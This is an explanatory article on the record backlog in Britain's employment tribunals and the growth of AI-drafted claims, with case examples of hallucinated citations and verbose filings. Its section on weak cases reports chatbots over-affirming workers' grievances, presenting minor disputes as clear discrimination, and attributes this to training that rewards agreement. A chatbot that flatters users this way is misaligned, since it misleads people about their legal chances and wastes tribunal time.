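# AI-drafted claims and the record backlog in Britain's employment tribunals, 2025–2026

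## How employment tribunals work and why they had a backlog before AI

Employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers in Great Britain, such as claims of unfair dismissal, unpaid wages and discrimination. In August 2026 the press reported that the tribunals had a record 64,000 unresolved claims from individual workers, and that claims drafted with AI tools were adding to their workload. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* (2026) linked the tools to a surge in filings and to long submissions that judges struggled to get through. Scottish Legal News ran the headline *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*.

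AI could lengthen the tribunals' queue by bringing in more claims and by making each claim slower to decide. But it did not start the queue, because the tribunals already had tens of thousands of claims waiting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Parliament created the tribunals in 1964 to hear appeals about training levies. In 1968 the Donovan Report, by a royal commission on trade unions and employers, called for labour tribunals with "an easily accessible, speedy, informal and inexpensive procedure", and Parliament later gave the existing tribunals a wide range of employment rights to enforce. They took their present name in 1998. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), a judgment about tribunal fees, recounts this history and adds that workers have no other forum for most claims to enforce these rights. Law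 Gazette (2026) counts more than 100 types of claim. Since 1975 the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), a separate body, has heard appeals on points of law.

### One claim, from dismissal to judgment

In an invented case, an employer dismisses a warehouse worker on 2 March 2026 for a theft that she says she did not commit. She wants to claim unfair dismissal, and her four years in the job meet the service requirement. An employee dismissed in 2026 generally needs two years' service, which drops to six months on 1 January 2027, according to Peninsula's *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes into force*.

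She has three months, so her time runs out on 1 June. Before filing, she must contact Acas, the public body that conciliates in workplace disputes, for early conciliation. A conciliator contacts both sides and tries to get them to settle, though neither has to take part. The talks can now last up to 12 weeks, as Stevens & Bolton's *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026* (2026) notes. Conciliation stops the clock on the time limit, according to Forsters' *Extension of time limits*, so if she contacts Acas on 2 April and the talks use all 12 weeks, she can still file until late August. The basic limit rises to six months for dismissals and other acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to Thompsons Solicitors, a firm that represents trade unions.

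If the talks fail, Acas issues a certificate and she fills in the ET1, the form that starts a claim. On it she states who employed her, what kind of claim she is making, what happened and what she wants. She pays no fee. Once the tribunal accepts the claim, it sends a copy to the employer, who has 28 days to reply on another form, the ET3.

The next stage is case management, in which a judge prepares the dispute for a tribunal to decide. The judge sets dates for the two sides to exchange documents, agree a single bundle and swap witness statements. In a simple case, a standard letter sets these dates. In a harder one, the judge holds a preliminary hearing and works with the parties through a list of issues, the exact questions the tribunal must answer. The judge can also strike out a hopeless claim, or order a claimant to pay a deposit before continuing with a weak one.

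The list of issues often surprises people. In the warehouse worker's case, the tribunal mainly has to decide whether the employer honestly believed that she stole, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, and whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her for it. Whether she actually stole anything is not the main question. Someone without legal advice can easily write ten pages to prove their innocence and hardly mention the investigation. A judge then has to identify the legal claim in the story, which takes time whether a person or an AI wrote it.

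At the final hearing the judge listens to the witnesses, reads the documents and gives a judgment, either on the day or later in writing. If the worker wins, she will usually get compensation, and very occasionally her job back. Either side may appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), but only by arguing that the tribunal got the law wrong.

Many claims never reach that point. According to figures before the Supreme Court, a third of claims in 2011/12 settled through Acas. Claimants who win are not always paid. The court cited a 2013 government study in which only 53% of successful claimants had received any of their award before taking enforcement action. Of those who took enforcement action, 35% still received nothing.

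### Tracks, lawyers and costs

Judges sort claims into tracks by how much work they will need. The short track takes simple claims for money, such as unpaid wages or holiday pay. Ordinary unfair dismissal claims go to the standard track, and the most complex claims, mainly discrimination and whistleblowing, go to the open track. If the warehouse worker adds that her manager wanted to get rid of her because of her disability, or because she had reported a safety failing, her claim moves to the open track and involves more legal tests, more witnesses and a longer hearing. When ministers classified claims to set fees in 2013, they said the simplest kind usually needed about one hour at a hearing. An open-track case can take days or weeks.

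Just over half of single claims, which one person brings alone, were heavy claims on the open track, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *ET NUG minutes 3 April 2023* (2024). The minutes are from a meeting between senior judges and the lawyers and advisers who use the tribunals.

Many claimants are litigants in person, meaning they run their own case without a lawyer, mostly because of the cost. In England and Wales, legal aid (public funding of lawyers for people who cannot afford them) excludes most employment disputes, with discrimination the main exception. Paying a lawyer privately seldom makes sense for a small claim. The median award for unpaid wages in 2013 was £900, according to figures in the Supreme Court's judgment, and a solicitor's fees could reach that before the first hearing.

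Free help is scarce. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising evidence to a parliamentary committee, reports that about 3 of the 28 Citizens Advice offices in London have a specialist employment adviser. The Free Representation Unit, a charity that supplies advocates, can take around 400 cases a year across London and the South East. It typically steps in only once the tribunal has fixed a hearing. By then the claimant has written the ET1 and gone through case management alone.

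In the ordinary civil courts, a winner can usually make the loser pay the legal bill, but that rule has never applied in employment tribunals. A tribunal judge can make a costs order, which requires one party to pay some or all of the other's legal costs, but generally only against someone who has behaved vexatiously or otherwise unreasonably. Withers' *As the employment tribunal system struggles employment lawyers propose solutions* describes the starting point as each side paying its own costs, and reports a proposal to introduce loser-pays costs for the claims that use most tribunal time. The present rule protects a worker who brings an honest claim and loses. It also means that neither a worker who wins nor an employer who defeats a bad claim can normally recover their legal costs.

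Official statistics do not show how many claimants lack a lawyer today. The Ministry of Justice has suspended its annual figures on representation and on costs awarded because of a change of computer system that began in July 2022, according to its *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June. The gap covers the years in which chatbots spread.

### What the official figures count

The Ministry of Justice publishes three numbers for the tribunals each quarter. Receipts are the claims received in the period. The ministry counts a claim once a tribunal has accepted it as valid, as Hornsey and Larter (2026), in *Employment tribunals*, explain. Disposals are the claims concluded, whether by judgment, settlement, withdrawal or striking out. The open caseload is whatever remains unresolved on the last day. One rule connects them:

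open caseload at the end = open caseload at the start + receipts − disposals

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for January to March gives 50,000 single claims received and 26,000 disposed of in the year to March 2026. The open caseload rose by roughly the difference of 24,000, to 64,000. AI can affect the total only by changing receipts or disposals. Chatbots could raise receipts by leading more people to claim, or lower disposals by making claims longer and more muddled, so that judges finish fewer of them. Fewer judges or harder cases can also make the queue grow, even if receipts don't rise.

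Multiple claims are groups of claims against the same employer that the tribunals handle together, such as an equal pay dispute involving thousands of council workers. At the end of March 2026 there were 467,000 open multiple claims, grouped into 7,500 lead cases. A headline figure of half a million people waiting for a tribunal includes these claims. Multiple claims can also cause sudden changes in the totals. In December 2021 the tribunals formally closed 48,000 claims against British Airways that the claimants had withdrawn over several years, so disposals rose sharply without a matching increase in work. Single claims are a better guide to the pressure on judges, so from here on "backlog" means open single claims unless otherwise stated.

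A third count, of "cases", explains why some figures seem to clash. MFMac's *Employment Law* (2026) gives 58,000 open single claims in December 2025, while campaigners and journalists widely cited over 65,000 open cases for the same month. The gap of about 7,000 is close to the number of lead multiple cases, so both figures are probably right.

The official series covers Great Britain. Scotland is included, as the ministry attributes a spike in disposals in 2023/24 to equal pay claims against Glasgow City Council. Northern Ireland is excluded because it has its own industrial tribunals. Several law firms mistakenly label the figures "England and Wales". The mistake is understandable, since the Scottish tribunals have their own president and some other figures, including those for judges, cover only England and Wales.

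### The fees of 2013 to 2017

Claimants paid no fee for almost fifty years, until the government introduced fees on 29 July 2013. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, then cost £160 to start and £230 for a hearing, £390 in all. A claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination cost £250 to start and £950 for a hearing, £1,200 in all. Poorer claimants could apply to have the fee reduced or waived, but in most cases not if their household had savings of £3,000 or more. Ministers wanted users to bear some of the tribunals' cost, and hoped fees would encourage early settlement and deter weak claims.

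Officials' more pessimistic assumption before the fees began was that demand would fall by 5% for every £100 charged, or about 20% for a wage claim and 60% for unfair dismissal. The number of claims that tribunals accepted then fell by 66–70% and stayed down. In its own review, the ministry said an improving economy might explain a drop of about 8% in single claims and attributed the rest to the fees. Claims with the lower fee fell further than those with the higher one, which makes sense because few people will spend £390 to pursue a few hundred pounds that the employer may never pay.

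The fees also failed to select for stronger claims. The success rate fell after the fees were introduced, though it should have risen if they had mainly deterred people with weak cases. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, accepted in court that there was no basis for thinking that only stronger cases were going ahead.

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and on 26 July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously struck them down. According to the court's summary, the fees had been unlawful from the day ministers made them because they prevented access to justice. The judges said fees must be reasonably affordable in real life, and that a household cannot afford a fee if it must give up an acceptable standard of living to pay it. They also said that even an affordable fee blocks access to justice when it makes a claim pointless to bring. The higher fee for complex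 claims also discriminated indirectly against women, who brought a larger share of those claims.

Claims then rose sharply, according to HRreview's *Employment tribunal delays stretch towards 2030*. Governments have twice considered reintroducing fees, but filing remains free. One consultation ran until March 2024 (Pinsent Masons, *Rebecca Sulley tells HRNews about users' current experience of employment tribunals*). In October 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, ruled out a newer plan within days of it surfacing (Solicitors Journal, *Employment tribunals on the brink of collapse*).

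The fee episode is the best evidence of how strongly the number of claims responds to the cost of making one. A few hundred pounds kept most claimants away. Chatbots reduce the work of writing a claim, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on the number made. But the effect is harder to measure than that of a fee, which is the same for everyone and starts on a known date. Nobody knows exactly when claimants began using chatbots to write ET1 forms, or how many people the writing had been putting off.

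### The pandemic, and two changes of database

Before Covid-19, the tribunals received about 750 single claims a week. In the last three months of 2020, as redundancies rose, they received more than 1,000 a week. Citizens Advice's *Tribunal trouble*, written during the pandemic, described rising demand and restricted capacity, and the government opened temporary courtrooms to help. A survey of more than 700 employment lawyers, reported in New Law Journal, found that the tribunals were slower at everything than in March 2020, including answering the phone.

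The surge had passed by 2022, when the tribunals received 30,907 single claims, about 600 a week and a fifth below the pre-pandemic rate. The open caseload was still 45,000 that December, according to the figures then available.

The size of the queue is harder to establish because the tribunals changed databases. They moved to a new system between March and May 2021, leaving a gap in that quarter's statistics, and began moving single claims to another in July 2022. For several years the ministry combined figures from the two later systems using a temporary method that overstated the number of claims, partly by counting some twice. It corrected the method in 2025/26 and revised the earlier figures, but thinks the open caseload may still be about 3% too high.

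Comparing figures published at different times will therefore show rises and falls that never happened. The table lists the main figures for the period before April 2025, including a count for autumn 2022 from the University of Cambridge (2026), two sets of figures from Personnel Today, and the first official total for March 2025, which City AM's *'It can't cope'* reported.

| Date | Open caseload | What the figure covers | Source |
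|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 32,000 | "outstanding cases", in a 2026 account | University of Cambridge |
| December 2022 | 45,000 | single claims, as first published | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
| December 2022 | 50,518 | all open cases | Personnel Today |
| December 2023 | 33,000 | single claims | Personnel Today |
| December 2024 | 43,000 | single claims | Personnel Today |
| March 2025 | 45,000 | single claims, as first published | City AM |
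| March 2025 | about 41,000 | single claims, implied by the 2026 revision | Ministry of Justice |

Much of the apparent drop of 12,000 during 2023 was almost certainly a correction. The president of the tribunals in England and Wales told users in April 2023 that the figure of 45,000 was at least 10–15% too high, which would put the true number at around 40,000 or less, and the Cambridge count is lower still. The backlog seems to have been between 32,000 and 40,000 when ChatGPT appeared. It then grew by about 10,000 in 2024. In the last quarter of that year the tribunals took in 11,000 single claims and disposed of 9,600. Some of those claimants may well have used a chatbot, but nobody counted how many did.

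The revision matters even more for receipts. City AM reported 42,000 single claims for 2024/25, or roughly 810 a week, above the pre-pandemic average. The percentage changes that the ministry published in June 2026 imply a revised total of about 36,000, or roughly 690 a week, below that average. Whether the tribunals faced an unusual number of claims before April 2025 therefore depends on which edition of the statistics is used, and the later edition is more likely to be right.

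### Too few judges or too many claims?

The fullest case that the backlog is a failure of funding is *Employment Tribunals in crisis*, a May 2026 report by the Work Rights Centre, a charity that advises migrants and other disadvantaged workers on employment. The charity analysed ministry statistics, obtained further data under freedom of information law, interviewed practitioners and read the minutes of the tribunals' user group. Labour Hub's *'Four years for a hearing'* (2026) set out the main findings. There were 19% fewer employment judges in post than in 2022. In the two years to March 2025, the backlog grew more than three times as fast as the number of days judges sat. Judges in London had caseloads more than twice those of judges elsewhere in England and five times those of judges in Wales.

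The charity concluded from this that long underinvestment, not an exceptional number of claims, had produced the backlog. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026), the law firm's summary for employers, supports this conclusion by pointing out that the tribunals once handled far more claims than this without falling behind. Solicitor News' *Employment Tribunal backlog soars past 65,000 cases in justice crisis* describes the charity's proposed remedies, which include more money for judges and a wider role for the Fair Work Agency, the new labour enforcement body. The charity estimated that about a tenth of the open caseload could leave the tribunals if the agency took over claims for unpaid wages.

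The number of judges fell by about a fifth from 2022, but sitting days did not fall nearly as much. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'National disgrace'* (2026), whose reporter saw the research before publication, puts the number of judges in England and Wales at 308, which implies about 380 in 2022. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *ET NUG minutes 6 November 2023* (2024) record an allocation of 34,000 sitting days for Great Britain in 2023/24, more than the year before. Judges sat for 33,787 days in 2024/25, according to Spencer West's *Employment tribunals feel weight of claims as hearing dates stretch to 2030* (2026). Part-time judges paid by the day make up some of the difference.

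The comparison between growth in the backlog and growth in sitting days is also weaker than it sounds, because the backlog is a stock and sitting days are a flow. If judges sat for the same number of days every year and slightly more claims came in than were closed, the backlog would keep growing while sitting days stayed flat. The comparison therefore shows that capacity did not catch up, but not whether the cause was a shortage of judges or a rise in claims.

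The regional gap is better evidence. Workers in Cardiff and Croydon can use the same chatbots and are covered by the same employment law, yet the judge in Croydon has several times as many cases. In November 2023, every vacancy for a salaried employment judge in England and Wales was in London or the South East, where the tribunals were trying to fill the equivalent of 50 full-time posts. London may also attract more complicated disputes, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

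Money alone would not have closed the gap, because the tribunals could pay for more hearings than they had judges to hold. The allocation for 2024/25 was about 1,000 sitting days higher than the 34,591 funded for 2026/27, and some 1,800 of the days funded for 2024/25 went unused. The Ministry of Justice told the Bureau that its current allocation exceeds the number of days judges sat in previous years. That is true, but the Bureau pointed out that the allocation is a ceiling that the tribunals generally fail to reach.

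Sarah Fraser Butlin and Catherine Barnard, the Cambridge lawyers who produced the count for autumn 2022, put more weight on the claims themselves. In research backed by the Employment Lawyers Association, whose members act for both workers and employers, they named the rising volume of discrimination and whistleblowing claims as a significant cause of the backlog. These claims involve many documents and difficult law, and now make up as much as 70% of those the tribunals receive. The two explanations are compatible, because a judge who once cleared several wage claims in a day may now spend a week on one discrimination case, and the same 34,000 days then produce fewer disposals.

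The ministry's count of sitting days would miss part of that extra work because it excludes the time employment judges spend in chambers, reading papers and writing case management orders. If claim forms and applications get longer, they add to this uncounted time first.

The charity's argument mostly holds for the years to March 2025. On the revised figures, claims arrived a little more slowly than before the pandemic, and hearing time was roughly flat while cases became more demanding. The argument does not hold for 2025/26, when single claims rose by 39%. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* for October to December 2025 put them at their highest level since 2012/13, the last full year before fees. Irwin Mitchell's remark in May 2026 that there was "little evidence" of workers bringing more claims was already out of date.

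The Work Rights Centre argued that the loss of legal aid and the shortage of free advice had pushed workers towards AI tools, and that the claims they prepared with these tools were adding to the number of complex cases.

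## How workers came to draft claims with AI, and what goes wrong

According to SCL's *False citations*, the first reported UK ruling on case law invented by a chatbot came from a tax appeal. Felicity Harber was contesting a £3,265 penalty from HM Revenue & Customs without a lawyer. She gave the tax tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers with excuses like hers had won, but neither the tax authority nor the judges could find any of them. When the tribunal asked whether she had used a tool like ChatGPT, she said it was "possible". In December 2023 Judge Anne Redston accepted that Harber had not known the cases were fake. According to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*, the judge added that invented judgments waste time and money that other people waiting for a hearing need.

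Claimants in employment tribunals were soon using the same tools. Ben Chiu, whom the now-collapsed law firm Axiom Ince dismissed in September 2023, used AI to help draft his schedule of loss, the document that lists the money a claimant wants. According to Legal Futures' *"AI has its limits", tribunal tells ex-Axiom Ince employee*, the judge accepted his figures for his new salary, pension and car but called the other losses "misconceived" and said AI "has its limitations". Chiu won £16,262, and the employer did not defend the claim.

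Miss M Wright, a secretary at SFE Chetwode in Leicestershire, brought the case that made the national news. She said that she had got two pots of mouldy cheese with a jacket potato at work in May 2024, and that the company had punished her for complaining. The company said the mould was pepper, and the judge could not tell from the photographs. The company dismissed her that July, alleging that she had been rude and unproductive. She had worked there for about a year, too short for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. But a worker needs no minimum service if the employer dismissed them for a protected disclosure, meaning whistleblowing that the law protects from retaliation.

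In a ruling reported in January 2025, Judge Richard Adkinson struck out her unfair dismissal claims as "doomed to fail". He let her pursue the complaint about the cheese if she first paid a £1,000 deposit, according to BBC News' *Secretary can sue over mouldy cheese claim*. Law Gazette reported the terms as a deposit plus £1,000 towards the employer's costs.

A charity had helped Wright write her claim form, and she had used ChatGPT for her witness statement and submissions, adding her own details. rradar's *The use of AI by claimants in employment law cases*, written for employers, quotes the judge, who found the claim form clear and the ChatGPT documents "verbose" but on the right issues. He found her spoken arguments vague and had "a strong feeling" that she was pursuing a claim she did not understand. The case became a cautionary tale about AI, though the judge declined to discuss the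 technology and the ChatGPT documents were more relevant than her spoken arguments. The contrast between the documents and her spoken arguments worried him. Judges could once get some idea from the papers of how well a claimant understood the case, but now they may not find out until the hearing.

During 2025 employers' lawyers began to describe AI drafting as common. In HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk*, Ailie Murray of the law firm Travers Smith said her team was "increasingly" seeing it in grievances and claims. By the summer of 2026 a judge could treat it as routine. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs T Preston v Teledyne FLIR*, the judge said that a seven-page application appeared to come from AI software and that this "in itself, is not an issue", though the tribunal had stayed alert to errors.

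### The tools

Workers mostly hear about general chatbots first, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have free versions. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, by Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that defends employers, describes people using chatbots throughout a dispute, from the internal grievance to early conciliation and the ET1 claim form. An AI-drafted claim is one in which a generative AI tool wrote all or part of the form or supporting documents. Often nobody can be sure which claims these are. Lawyers look for American spellings and long dashes, but as rradar concedes, users can edit these out, and plenty of people write that way anyway.

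Grapple Law, a product for claimants, grew out of Monaco Solicitors, a London firm that acts only for employees. The founder, Alex Monaco, said the firm received about 100 enquiries a day and turned most of them away because the claims were worth too little for a "no win, no fee" deal and the people could not afford hourly fees. In 2020 the firm won a £99,000 grant from the government-backed agency Innovate UK to develop an automated service, which it later spun out as Grapple, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm spins out employment advice AI into standalone business*.

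A Grapple user describes the dispute and uploads evidence. Grapple then assesses the case and drafts whatever the user needs next: a grievance, a "without prejudice" letter (a settlement letter that neither side can normally show to the tribunal) or the grounds of claim for the ET1 form. It can also send the letters and estimate what the claim is worth, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Law Without Lawyers?* (2025).

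Grapple Law's *Terms & policies* make advice free to individuals "up to a reasonable level". One healthcare worker used the service after her employer put her on a performance improvement plan. By the company's account, Grapple drafted her grievance, sent a settlement letter on its own letterhead and assessed each offer until the employer raised it. She settled for £30,000, of which Grapple took 15%, or £4,500. In Legal Futures' *AI employment law firm negotiates £30k settlement for client*, she said she had felt "completely outmatched" by her employer's lawyers. AI drafting can also keep disputes out of the tribunal queue when employers settle before workers file claims.

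Users can find it hard to tell what kind of business Grapple is. Its terms promise "legal advice and law firm representation", and Monaco Solicitors' *Grapple Law* calls it an "AI-only law firm". But no legal regulator supervises it, whereas Garfield.law, another AI-only practice, is regulated. The barrister Emma McIlveen (2026), in *I'm Not Represented — I Just Used an App*, tells employers' solicitors that a Grapple user is a litigant in person. They can therefore write to the user directly, though the reply is often another polished AI letter that does not address their points. She also warns that a worker who uploads payroll or disciplinary records may be breaching data protection law.

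Grapple's competitors include Contend, which offers a similar service, and a smaller website with a five-step questionnaire. The site's page *Generate Your ET1 Particulars of Claim* advertises that the questionnaire generates the grounds of claim in minutes, with "No legal knowledge required". Users see a preview before paying. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* page puts a solicitor's charge for the same document at £500 or more.

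The best-known failure involving Grapple happened in the County Court, which hears ordinary civil claims. A claimant without a lawyer had relied heavily on the service in an employer's liability claim, the kind people usually bring over an injury at work. The employer's insurer, NFU Mutual, suspected fraud. *AI in the dock* (Laight and Laver, 2026) reports that the claim was out of time, left out key facts, and came without medical evidence or a schedule of loss. The claimant had also skipped the steps parties must take before suing, and the text contained prompts the tool had given the claimant. The court struck the claim out and ordered the claimant to pay £3,500 in costs.

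Laight and Laver work for DAC Beachcroft, the firm that defended the case, and they acknowledge that the judgment did not criticise the technology itself. Their account does not show how many of the mistakes came from the software. A claimant who has missed the deadline is out of time however they draft the claim. Grapple's terms also describe a service for employment law and some insurance disputes, so this claimant may have used it for something it was not meant to do.

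### How five lines become twelve pages

Take the invented warehouse worker again. Suppose she asks a chatbot to write her tribunal claim and types five lines:

> They sacked me on 2 March for stealing headphones. I didn't do it. The meeting took ten minutes and they wouldn't show me the CCTV. Last year they caught a man on my shift stealing and only gave him a warning. In January I told my manager that pallets were blocking a fire exit. He was annoyed. They owe me a week's holiday pay.

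A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. After a request for a tribunal claim, the likely text is something that looks like a legal document, with headings, numbered paragraphs and sections of Acts of Parliament. The result might run to twelve pages. One invented paragraph could read:

> The Claimant's dismissal was a calculated act of retaliation for her protected disclosure concerning a serious and imminent danger to life, contrary to section 103A of the Employment Rights Act 1996. By deliberately suppressing exculpatory CCTV footage, the Respondent further destroyed the relationship of trust and confidence, subjected the Claimant to victimisation under section 27 of the Equality Act 2010 and denied her the right to a fair trial.

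The draft is based on what she typed, but some of the facts have changed. "He was annoyed" has become a calculated act of retaliation. The refusal to show her the CCTV has become the suppression of footage that would clear her, although she has never seen it. Some of the law cited is irrelevant. The section on victimisation protects people who complain about discrimination, but she complained about a fire exit. The right to a fair trial does not normally apply to a disciplinary meeting at a private company. Section 103A, on dismissal for whistleblowing, might apply.

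The other eleven pages would mostly repeat the same facts under different headings, with the ten-minute meeting appearing once under procedure, again under trust and confidence and again under compensation. A judge has to get from there to three issues:

1. Was the dismissal for theft fair, given the ten-minute meeting, the CCTV she never saw and the mere warning that a colleague got for stealing?
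2. Is she claiming that the employer dismissed her mainly because she reported the fire exit and, if so, did it?
3. How much holiday pay does it owe her?

The second issue is the expensive one, because a whistleblowing claim goes on the open track, and she may never have intended to raise it. An adviser would have asked her about it before writing anything, but now a judge has to, probably months later at a preliminary hearing.

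Making a claim longer takes almost no effort with a chatbot, which can add ten pages in seconds. Someone writing by hand gets tired, and a solicitor's client has to pay for each extra hour. A worker who does not know the law also cannot tell which paragraphs to delete, so leaving everything in feels safer. When the employer replies, the worker can paste the reply into the chatbot and get another document.

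A real claimant, anonymised as CX, sent a tribunal 47 pages of this kind after she had won. The tribunal had upheld complaints against the justice secretary of sex discrimination, harassment and discrimination over her vegan beliefs, Law Gazette reported. In April 2026 it awarded her £53,782.86. Two days later she asked it to reconsider the amount, in four documents of 18, 10, 14 and 5 pages, the second of which had "concise summary" in its title.

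In *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, an Employment Tribunal case, Judge Annand reduced CX's 47 pages to six numbered arguments. She thought AI had written the pages because they were long, highly repetitive and hard to understand in places. She said it would have been easier if CX had written out her points in a single document, "using their own words".

The application would have failed even with better editing, because five of its six arguments were that the tribunal had got the law wrong or given too few reasons, and those belong in an appeal to the EAT. One of these five was a serious point about the tribunal's decision to cut CX's compensation for financial loss by 80%. A lawyer could have told her in a few minutes that she was applying to the wrong place. The judge refused the application in June.

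The judge inferred that CX had used AI, but some litigants wrote long, repetitive documents before chatbots existed. CX had also given the tribunal a 220-page rebuttal of a psychiatrist's report, which the judge did not attribute to AI.

### Cases that do not exist

A hallucinated citation is an AI-generated reference to a case or law that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. It has the same cause as the irrelevant law in the warehouse worker's claim. In legal writing, a case usually follows a statement of principle, so a model tends to generate one there, with a plausible name, year and reference number, whether or not a court decided it. In Harber's tax appeal, the judge quoted the Solicitors Regulation Authority's explanation that such systems have no concept of "reality".

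Invented cases can contain fragments of real ones. Two of Harber's nine invented cases resembled actual tax decisions and shared surnames with them. The taxpayer had lost in both those decisions.

The most extreme employment example comes from the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, which describes facing a claimant who had no lawyer and submitted a document citing 46 cases. Nine of the cases did not exist, and the other 37 were real but misrepresented. The firm's lawyers searched for each one and drew up a table of the errors for the tribunal. The claimant responded with a skeleton argument, which is meant to be a short written summary of a party's case. In it he said that his mistakes were honest and inadvertent, and cited another hallucinated case in support. The tribunal ordered him to pay several thousand pounds in costs.

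The firm does not name the case, so readers cannot compare its account with the judgment. If the firm's count is right, a simple search for the names would have exposed only the nine invented cases. To catch the other 37, someone had to know what each case decided.

Neat presentation makes the errors harder to spot. In *Peters v Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency*, a disability discrimination claim heard in September 2025, the claimant supplied a list of authorities and a separate document summarising each one, with references. At first glance his case was "meticulously prepared" (Diver, *When AI-generated law unravels*, 2026), but the tribunal found that ChatGPT had fabricated some of the authorities (New Law Journal, *AI grievances demand human judgement*, 2026).

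People with experience submit false citations too. In July 2025 a tribunal in Reading heard Mrs S Chanda's claim against Royal Mail. Her union representative said he had more than 13 years' experience of employment law and tribunals. On the evening of the third day he produced 499 pages of new documents and cited three cases to support admitting them. The tribunal found that two of the cases did not contain the principles he had cited them for and that the third did not exist. He accepted this but denied using AI, and could not explain where the citations had come from.

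In *Mrs S Chanda v Royal Mail Group Ltd* (2025), the Employment Tribunal found that false citations were unreasonable conduct "Whether generated using AI or not". It refused Royal Mail's request to strike out the claim because three and a half days of the hearing remained, enough to try the case fairly. The false citations were also a fairly small part of the trouble. Neither Chanda nor her representative had turned up on the first day, and the 499 pages caused further delay.

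Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three false-citation cases in the UK in February 2025. By October 2026 his collection had 100 entries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) places 24% of them in employment tribunals, more than in any other court or tribunal. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%.

Lee warns against reading too much into these figures. The collection includes suspected and disputed errors, and an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. One entry is CX's case, in which the judge suspected AI use but mentioned no false citation. The percentages also do not show which group makes mistakes most often.

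The collection's 24 entries are a poor guide to how common false citations are. A false citation is included only if someone checks it and a judge then writes about it, and many claims settle long before that. Tribunals received 50,000 single claims in the year to March 2026, but the small number of entries by comparison doesn't show that false citations are rare.

### Weak cases that look strong

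Employment lawyers often have to tell clients what they do not want to hear, and chatbots are worse at this. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Chatbots also have only the worker's account to go on. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper calls the result "over-affirmation", as when a chatbot presents a modest misunderstanding at work as clear discrimination. The firm also blames chatbots for encouraging hopeless requests for interim relief, an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker employed or paid until the full hearing.

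An Australian case shows the pattern unusually clearly because the worker left ChatGPT's advice in his application. The advice was that his employer had breached various employment laws and that he could take several legal actions. The official who heard the case found that the application did not address what the worker had to prove, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission*.

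In Northern Ireland, a judge had tried to warn a man suing the fire service about a precedent that could cause him difficulty. The man could not find the case and relied on an AI-generated conclusion that it helped him. The judge who later dismissed his claim because he had brought it too late said this could have seriously misled him about his chances, Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning* reported.

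rradar and Penningtons both argue that false confidence also prevents settlements, because workers with an inflated idea of their claim turn down reasonable offers. That seems plausible, but both firms write from the employer's side, where a worker who refuses a low offer for good reason can look much like one whom a chatbot has misled. Grapple's healthcare worker held out for more and got it.

### Evidence in someone else's words

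An AI-drafted witness statement raises a separate difficulty, because the statement is the witness's own evidence. In *Kaloudi Tsikni v Kontis*, a tribunal found that a woman had suffered sexual harassment, and the losing side objected that she had used ChatGPT to draft her statement. The tribunal already knew this and had called her back to give evidence in Greek, her first language, through a translator. It was satisfied that this had tested her account properly, and it refused to reconsider the judgment.

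In *Did The Use Of ChatGPT AI To Draft A Witness Statement Invalidate*, de Castro (2025) concludes that tribunals have little interest in how a witness statement is written, provided its contents are true. De Castro, who writes for didlaw, a firm known for disability discrimination work, suggests that tribunals may even be grateful for coherent statements from people without lawyers.

Other judges have been less relaxed. The judge in the Northern Ireland case called the claimant's use of AI "a very disturbing development". The claimant's statement contained few facts and a lot of legal argument, and he had to add evidence during cross-examination. In *Godwin v Godwin*, a case outside the employment tribunals, the judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words and treated the defendant's evidence with caution. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI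 to assist with witness statements* reports that one clue was the phrase "a digital assistant", which the judge thought an odd way to refer to an AI tool in spoken English. In *Kaloudi Tsikni* the tribunal overcame the problem by questioning the witness again, which takes hearing time.

### Help for people who have none

Many workers would have no help without a chatbot. Free advice is scarce, and Monaco's firm was turning away most people who contacted it before chatbots became popular. Monaco also estimates that the large majority of the country's 6,000 employment lawyers act for employers. He has a product to sell, but lawyers who act for employers accept part of his argument. Penningtons notes that one aim of the tribunals' rules is to put the parties on an equal footing, and that a free drafting tool appears to help with this.

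The Court of Appeal considered the conduct of a mother who had represented herself in a family case and used AI to prepare a document citing cases that did not exist. Lord Justice Baker said it was "entirely understandable" that people in her position turned to AI, and he found that she had not intended to mislead, Law Gazette reported. But he said that everyone, with or without a lawyer, has a duty to make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and support their argument.

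A litigant in person can carry out the first half of that duty, since many judgments are free to read online, though Harber had not known the websites existed. The second half is much harder, because someone who needed a chatbot to understand the law will struggle to notice errors in its account of a real case.

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a House of Lords committee that AI "can really help litigants in person have access to justice". Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a June 2026 speech to expert witnesses that AI-generated submissions by people without lawyers were "often, if not always, more concise" and made more sense, according to Law Gazette. The Expert Witness Institute, which hosted the speech, also reported his view that almost every prospective litigant now consults AI before seeing a lawyer.

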